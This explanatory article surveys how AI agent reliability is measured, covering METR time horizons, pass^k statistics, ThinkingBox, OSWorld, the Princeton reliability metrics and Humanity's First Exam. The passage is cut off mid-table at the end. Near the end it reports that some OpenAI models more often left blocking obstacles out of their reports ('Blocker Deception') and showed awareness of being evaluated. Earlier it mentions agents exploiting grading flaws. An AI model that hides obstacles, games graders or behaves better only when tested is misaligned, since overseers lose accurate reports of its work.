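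METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the models of the time almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that take people more than about four hours. METR suggested that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

### METR's time horizon

METR turned this pattern into a measure of ability. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

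1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, usually in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The geometric mean of the successful attempts' times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. The agent attempts every task six times, within limits on time and tokens.
3. METR looks for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the grading, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them.
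4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

The curve is logistic. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

$$P(t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log_2 h_{50} - \log_2 t]\big).$$

At $t = h_{50}$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These horizons give a slope of about 0.57, so each doubling of a task's length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%.

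A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people who are new to the project, not how long the agent works. People who already know the project take less time, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A task has to be one connected piece of work. METR wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. By the same reasoning, a three-hour AIME exam is 15 tasks of about 12 minutes each, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a model can do three hours of connected work.

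### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The $p^n$ formula has a simple equivalent for tasks measured in time. If the chance of a fatal error is the same in every minute of a task, then

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h_{50}}.$$

Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives $t = h_{50}\log_2(1/0.8)$, or about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For 99% success, the multiplier is 0.0145, or about a seventieth. By this formula, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take people less than two minutes.

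METR's estimates allow a comparison for 80% success. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

All three 80% horizons are shorter than they would be if the failure rate were constant, and the one for Opus 4.6 is less than a quarter of the predicted length. So these agents do worse on short tasks than you would expect from their performance on long ones.

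Much of this is probably because errors cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If the failure rate were the same for every task, six attempts at one of these tasks would all succeed or all fail at most 7% of the time. Some short tasks must be hard for the agent for reasons mostly unrelated to how long they take a person.

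The shape of METR's curve may explain some of the difference too. METR (2026) analysed its modelling choices and found that results on very easy tasks pull the curve towards a shallow slope, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. For recent models, other reasonable modelling choices lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Corrections half that size would make GPT-5's horizons consistent with a constant failure rate. Even the full corrections would not be enough for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon would still be 22% of its 50% horizon.

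METR doesn't report 99% horizons. To do so, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to 99% gives about half a minute, while assuming a constant failure rate gives two minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, but the difference between them shows how poorly the 50% horizon predicts the length of task an agent can complete almost every time.

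Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in its success rate could change the horizon a lot.

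### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR's suite had few tasks left that the best models could not do. It had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon is close to or beyond the length of those tasks, and a few results can shift the estimate by many hours.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Although she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, by March she considered her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

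In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on abilities relevant to AI research and concluded that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

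METR's update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored these evaluations found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

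These additions address the shortage of hard tasks, but the time humans need to complete them is difficult to measure. Each human attempt at a month-long task takes a month of paid expert work, so METR has to estimate more of the times. Cotra noted in March that estimates were already more common for the suite's longest tasks. Open-ended tasks are also difficult to grade. A program can run the tests on a piece of software, but METR's staff had to read the proposed evaluations and judge whether they were good.

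The results also complicate the contrast between mathematics and agentic work. Reinforcement learning has improved models most where a program can check success, which includes both competition mathematics and much agentic coding. A model trained this way could do well at both and still be poor at choosing a research direction. But two kinds of judgment task are weak evidence for a general rule. Kapoor, who co-led the Holistic Agent Leaderboard study, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

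*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its figures for how long people take to do each task, which the original analysis treats as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

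The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any one model's horizon, but the growth rate depends on the period. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, while Cotra says horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

### Several attempts at one task

A time horizon combines results from many different tasks. Another way to study reliability is to give an agent the same task several times. If its chance of success on one attempt is $\rho$, and attempts are independent, then

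$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-\rho)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \rho^k.$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that they all do. An agent with a 70% success rate has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.3³ = 97% and a pass^3 of 0.7³ = 34%. The gap widens with more attempts.

Testers calculate each measure for every task, then average the results across the benchmark. The order matters because the average pass@1 doesn't determine the other two measures. An agent that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 of 70%. If runs are independent, an agent that solves every task 70% of the time has the same pass@1, but a higher pass@3 and a lower pass^3.

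Without tools, the Kimi model in the *AlphaDiana* experiments was consistent across repeated runs on AIME 2026, so its pass@1 and pass^4 were both 97%.

The right measure depends on how people use the agent. A programmer with good tests can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 is a fair guide. A customer who wants to change a flight can't inspect five attempts, and a wrong one may already have cancelled her ticket. An airline that wants the same request handled correctly every time needs an agent with a high pass^k.

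Pass^k does not measure a company's overall failure rate, though it is easy to misread that way. If 20 customers each make a different request, an agent with a pass@1 of 70% will satisfy 14 of them on average, whether its failures are concentrated in a few kinds of request or spread across all kinds. Concentrated failures are still easier to manage, because the company can send those kinds of request to people.

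### What eight successes in ten runs can show

Testers don't know $\rho$ and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs on a task, the standard estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The second formula gives the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, there are 45 ways to choose 8 runs, and only one leaves out both failures, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or about 2%.

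Calculating 0.8⁸ instead gives 17%, which is correct only if the agent's true success rate is exactly 80%, and 8 out of 10 is just a rough estimate of that rate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this method gives too high an answer on average, because raising a noisy estimate to a high power exaggerates lucky results more than unlucky ones.

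The size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose the true success rate really is 80%, so the true pass^8 is 17%:

| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Standard estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 7 | 20% | 0% | 6% |
| 6 or fewer | 12% | 0% | 2% or less |

The standard estimates average 17%, which is correct, and the shortcut estimates average 29%, when each result is weighted by how often it happens. But the standard estimate for a single task can be anything from 0% to 100%, so it is only useful when averaged over many tasks. Ten runs are also too few to estimate pass^k for any $k$ above 10. As with repeated attempts at AIME, more runs can't make up for too few tasks.

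### From τ-bench to ThinkingBox

Pass^k comes from Yao and colleagues' 2024 paper on τ-bench, the customer-service test behind the flight example. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. So GPT-4o was reliable on some tasks and unreliable on many others, although a few of its failures came from errors in the test.

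ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, takes this approach further with a benchmark of 507 business tasks. Li and colleagues ran every model 20 times on each task. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the records, so an earlier attempt can't affect a later one.

In one task from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent must ask for her booking reference and find out that she wants to be away from lifts and ice machines. It must then add the request to her booking and mark the support ticket as solved, with the right reason. As in τ-bench, a program compares the final records with the correct ones. A language model also checks whether the agent told her that the room is subject to availability.

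The first four rows below come from Li and colleagues' paper and Microsoft's account of the test, and the last two come only from Microsoft's. The final column is pass^20 divided by pass@1, which is the share of a model's successful runs that were on tasks it solved all 20 times.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Successes on tasks it always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
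| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.3% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 13.8% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.7% | 3.2% | 8% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about one point apart on a single attempt, which is within the margin of error, but 22 points apart on pass^20. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 also have nearly the same pass@1, and Opus 4.6 is again much more consistent. However, Kimi K2.6 solved more tasks at least once, with a pass@20 of 84% against 70% for Opus 4.6. A launch table with one success rate per model would not show these differences.

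GPT-5.4 solved 128 of the 507 tasks every time and never solved 45. It solved the other 334, about two thirds of the benchmark, only some of the time. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer.

These pass^20 scores look low partly because the measure requires an agent to succeed at a task 20 times in a row. An agent that succeeded 99% of the time on every task would have a pass^20 of only 82%. The scores are therefore not comparable with GPT-4o's pass^8 on τ-bench, and they don't show that newer agents are less reliable.

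The ranking differs sharply from the mathematics results. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but the model's pass@1 here was 58.3%, seven points below that of the older GPT-5.4. The standard errors are about two points each, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. All the models used the same prompts and tools, which may have suited some better than others. Small differences in set-up might also explain why Opus 4.6 scores 37.9% in Microsoft's account but 32.1% in the paper.

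Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by their most visible problem. In 80% of them on average, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 97%. In another 10% of failures, the agent's change went through but was wrong, such as an update to the wrong record. These labels describe what went wrong in a run, not necessarily why.

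Training can make an agent more consistent without teaching it to solve many new tasks. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning in ThinkingBox, and its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu, who also worked on the benchmark, found that after training the model's success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, but its pass@20 hardly changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model better at tasks it could already do some of the time.

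### Repeated runs on a computer desktop

Agents that work by mouse and keyboard show a similar gap. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, using a scaffold called Agent S3. GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% in all ten runs.

One possible cause of the differences between runs is the randomness with which a model chooses its words. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three small open models, so that the same input always produced the same output. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three still failed tasks that they had solved on another run, presumably because small differences on the screen led them to act differently.

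Unclear instructions had a larger effect. Many OSWorld tasks allow several reasonable interpretations, but the grader accepts only some of them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the grader required. In separate tests, they let the agent retry a failed task up to five times, either with no explanation or with feedback from a simulated user on what was wrong. These are the pass^3 scores:

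| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without an explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clear instructions worked slightly better than up to five retries without an explanation. Clear instructions helped both agents solve more tasks and succeed more consistently. With the original instructions, after GPT-5 succeeded at a task once, it had a 79% chance of succeeding in two more runs of the same task. Clearer instructions raised this to 85%. Kimi's figure stayed at about 70%, so ambiguity was not the main cause of its inconsistency.

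The clearer instructions used information from the grading program, and the simulated user could see why a run had failed. Real users can answer an agent's questions, but they can't give it that much help.

Agents also varied because they chose different plans. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues extracted plans from earlier runs, refined them and gave them to the agent for later attempts. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. A fixed plan seems to help an agent that often changes its approach, but can't help much if the agent already has a good plan and makes its mistakes while carrying it out.

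## Have newer models become more reliable or only more accurate?

The repeated runs on ThinkingBox and OSWorld show how inconsistent agents can be, but not whether they become more consistent as models improve. Measuring that requires running old and new models on the same tasks under the same conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models released over about two years. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but reliability rose only a little, and some aspects of it hardly improved.

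### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues, who belong to the Princeton group behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, took their idea of reliability from industries where a failure can kill people. US aviation regulators, for instance, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. From the standards of such industries, the researchers drew four dimensions:

- Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task.
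- Robustness is how well it copes when conditions change.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules and how little harm it does when it does.

Twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, cover the four dimensions. Engineers usually define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system runs without failure for a set time under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate this probability for AI agents yet, because the field has not agreed on what counts as a failure or what range of requests an agent will face. They offer their metrics as a working substitute.

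The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. The models attempted the 26 airline tasks left in τ-bench after faulty ones were removed, and 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. A GAIA question may require an agent to browse the web, run code and read attached files, but the answer is a short fact that a program can check.

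Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then ran the tasks again with reworded instructions, with simulated faults in the tools, and with changes to the data format. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could. The reasoning models don't offer this setting, so those ran at their defaults.

### The same task five times

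The main measure of consistency looks only at outcomes. If there are $T$ tasks, and an agent succeeds in a share $p_1$ of its runs on the first, $p_2$ on the second and so on, its outcome consistency is

$$\frac{(2p_1-1)^2 + (2p_2-1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T-1)^2}{T}.$$

Outcome consistency scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can both average 80% and differ in consistency. If one solves the same 80% of tasks every time and never solves the others, its outcome consistency is 1. If the other has an 80% chance of success on every task, its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

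The metric is the chance that two runs of the same task end the same way, rescaled so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. For the second agent, that chance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, which becomes 0.36 after rescaling.

Using only five runs overstates the consistency of unpredictable agents, because luck will make some tasks look more one-sided than they are. The second agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score about 0.2 instead of 0. Rabanser and colleagues also corrected a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation in an early preprint of the paper, so consistency scores quoted from that preprint may not match the published ones.

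Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks.

The study also compares the actions that agents take in different runs. One metric compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares the order of the actions. Suppose an agent rebooks a flight by looking up the customer, then the reservation, then Saturday's flights, before it cancels the old booking and makes the new one. On a second run, it looks up the reservation before the customer. Both runs contain the same actions, so they score 1 on the first metric. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, and each sequence has five actions, so they score 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 on the second. Real agents were also much more consistent in how often they took each type of action than in the order. Their use of tokens and computing time also varied a lot between runs,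 especially on GAIA.

Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Part of the explanation may also be that the consistency metric rewards consistent failure. An agent with a 10% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, while one with a 70% chance scores only 0.16, although the second is more useful. The researchers attribute some models' high consistency on the hardest GAIA questions to consistent failure. Pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, gives no credit for failing every time.

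### Rewording, faults and new formats

Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\, 1\right)$$

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. If it does better under the changed conditions, it still scores 1.

Most models scored close to the maximum when the researchers altered data formats or made tools fail. The format changes were modest. A flight's departure time might change from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and field names might change in style. A language model trained on millions of web pages should have little trouble with these changes.

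The fault test also looks fairly easy. According to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the test software interferes with 20% of tool calls and then retries each one up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so the agent would receive an error on only about 2% of its calls. An agent that made ten calls would receive no errors in about four out of five runs. The high scores are therefore weak evidence about how agents would handle a serious outage.

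Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times as a hurried person might, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. On τ-bench, most leading models lost very little accuracy, but on GAIA, several models did much worse with the reworded questions, and sensitivity varied widely between models.

Rabanser and colleagues think the difference comes from the structure of the tasks. A customer-service agent has a small set of tools, so it will usually pick the right one even if it slightly misreads the request. On GAIA, a small misreading can lead the agent to run a completely different web search, and every later step builds on the results.

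The effect could be larger than the study measured, because some rewritten questions may be easier than the originals. In one of the paper's examples, the original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version names France and Paris, which leaves only the population to look up.

### Does the agent's confidence mean anything?

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. They then measured the calibration and discrimination of these ratings. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate successes from failures, measured by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about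 the success.

The Brier score combines the two. If $c_i$ is the agent's confidence on task $i$ as a fraction, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

$$\text{Brier score} = 1 - \frac{(c_1-y_1)^2 + (c_2-y_2)^2 + \dots + (c_T-y_T)^2}{T}.$$

Here are two imaginary agents that each succeed on 70% of tasks:

| | Always 70% confident | 95% confident on successes, 30% on failures |
|---|---|---|
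| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | No better than chance | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a person decide which results to check. With the second agent, a person could catch every failure by checking the results rated below 50%.

Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning their confidence is closer to their average success rate. Claude models are the best calibrated. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

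On τ-bench, the calibration plots show severe overconfidence in every model, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models. For most models, handing over the tasks the agent was least confident about would have raised accuracy no more than handing over tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. On GAIA, confidence was a more useful guide to which tasks to hand over. Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on that benchmark.

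Faulty tests can make an agent look overconfident. If it solves a task correctly but the answer key is wrong, its high confidence counts against it. Nearly all the models had better predictability scores on the 26 checked airline tasks than on the original 50. Consistency did not reliably improve, perhaps because an agent that follows the policy will fail a task every time if its answer key is wrong.

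### Broken rules

The safety evaluation used GPT-4o to check the record of each run for broken rules. On τ-bench, it checked whether the agent had changed a booking without authorisation, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped the identity check, or broken policy because a customer persuaded it to. This can reveal breaches that τ-bench's own grading misses.

If $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks with no violation, and $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, the safety score is

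$$1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}}).$$

An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. An agent that breaks rules in only 5% of tasks, but always with the maximum severity of 1, gets the same score, so the frequency and severity of violations are worth reading separately.

The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem in all the models. The drop in violations is probably the clearest improvement in the study, but it relies on assessments by GPT-4o, which is older and weaker than many of the models it assessed. Rabanser and colleagues list this reliance on a language model as a limitation.

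### Two years of small gains

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well.

Over the two years, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The three developers' models had similar scores, so the problem is not limited to one company. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy. They were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench or significantly more predictable on GAIA.

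The score's weighting explains part of the flat trend. Outcome consistency has a weight of one ninth, so raising it from 0.4 to 0.7 would add just 0.03 to the total. The fault and format tests together have a weight of two ninths, and most models were already near the maximum on both. By contrast, the Brier score has a weight of one third and tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.95, compared with 0.79 for the 70% agent in the table above, although neither agent's confidence distinguishes its failures from its successes. The results for each dimension are therefore more informative than the overall score.

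The study's online dashboard still gave the same conclusions in late November 2026. Princeton University's *Key Findings* lists small gains over 24 months, better calibration and low consistency. It also reports that an agent can be reliable on one of the two benchmarks and struggle on the other. The paper includes no models from after May 2026, so it can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 differ from this pattern.

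Reliability seems to have improved faster since then. On ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 solved far more tasks in all 20 runs than the older Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, although higher accuracy accounts for some of the increase. But GPT-6 Astra did worse there than the older GPT-5.4.

### Would enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be reliable, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always giving its confidence as 100%. But they don't conclude that developers need only keep raising accuracy, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep introducing harder benchmarks.

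The consistency formula shows how close to perfect an agent has to be. For an agent with average accuracy $a$, outcome consistency can't fall below $(2a-1)^2$, the value it takes when every task has the same chance of success:

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

An agent with 99% accuracy is more or less guaranteed to be consistent, but at 80%, one agent could fail on a known fifth of its tasks while another might fail on any of them. So the objection gets stronger as a kind of work becomes easy for agents, but it doesn't apply to most tasks in current agentic tests.

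Accuracy also doesn't guarantee robustness. An agent could complete every task in a benchmark as originally worded but do badly when users phrase their requests differently.

Another objection is that variety can be useful. A person who asks for ideas doesn't want the same list every time, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that people can reweight the metrics or leave some out to suit the job. This makes sense for the metrics on actions and their order, which lower an agent's score for varying its route even if every route leads to the right result. It is harder to justify leaving out the metric on outcomes, because few people would want an agent that sometimes gets the same refund right and sometimes gets it wrong.

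Rabanser and colleagues also think that agents should be more reliable the more autonomy they have. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be very useful if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

A more serious weakness is that the study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results, and they plan to add commercial ones such as Claude Code and Codex. With only 26 airline tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly eight points, so small differences between models on τ-bench could easily be due to chance. Some agents may also look more reliable in the study than they would be in practice, because developers sometimes need a higher temperature than the study used to get the best accuracy.

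### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Models can be unreliable even on short tasks without tools. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can answer easy questions correctly every time. The test, from Google DeepMind, has 544 questions, more than half of them with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models answer in a single turn, without tools.

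The questions come in 136 families of four, made up of an original and three variants with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Each model answers every question six times. If it gets $c_j$ of the six answers right on question $j$, its score for the family is

$$\text{family pass}^{\wedge}4 = \prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

This score estimates the chance that the model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions four times. A single error in 24 answers lowers the whole family's score to one third, because the question with the error scores 5/15.

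The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but their family scores averaged only 85.8%. The highest family score was 92.4%, which Faisal attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026). Faisal also writes that the best model fails nearly 8% of the time. That would be a misreading if it referred to single answers, since the top models got only 2% to 4% of those wrong.

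These models were more consistent than one would expect from their single-attempt scores. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. Their errors must therefore be concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text questions.

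Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including small, fast ones, and found that they differed much more in reliability than in best-case ability. Each model got at least one of 16 answers right in 98.5% to 100% of problem families, but the share of families in which a model got all 16 right ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from a test panel had failed, so the set isn't a fair sample of easy questions. They also dropped families if fewer than three out of four people solved the original question. Even then, people answered only 90.8% of the originals correctly, taking about a minute on each, so the best models made fewer errors than a typical person. All four people were right on 86 of the 136 originals (63%), but this figure isn't directly comparable with the models' family scores because it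 comes from four different people answering once each.

The exam also can't show a trend yet, because every model in the comparison came out in July 2026 or later. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private, which should make later comparisons more trustworthy.

### Obstacles left out of the report

Users can learn that something may have gone wrong from an agent's confidence rating or from its own account of its work. In some situations, OpenAI's latest models have become worse at reporting problems in those accounts. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their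 work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the two models, covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise a year's sales from 12 monthly files, but the June file is missing. An agent that stops and reports the problem has not finished the task, but the manager knows what to do next. An agent that summarises the other 11 months without mentioning June leaves her with a wrong total and no reason to check it. A success rate would count both runs as failures, but the second agent is much less predictable in Rabanser and colleagues' terms.

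According to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it may take more improper actions in real use than in a simulation, so the improvement in workplace behaviour may not fully carry over to real use.

OpenAI has partly dealt with the missing reports by changing the software around the models. It added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

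## How much of an agentic score belongs to the model?

OpenAI's new instructions in Codex reduced the omissions without any change to the model. Benchmark scores also depend on more than the model. Milletarì and Kundu define an agent's chance of success on a task for a fixed model, scaffold, environment and grader, because changing any of them can change the result. Limits on time, tokens and computing power also affect scores. A new model's higher score may therefore come partly from a better scaffold or looser limits.

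### ARC-AGI-3 with two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so an agent that finishes every game inefficiently won't get full marks. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

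In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. The GPT-6 Astra scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Developer's adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | – |
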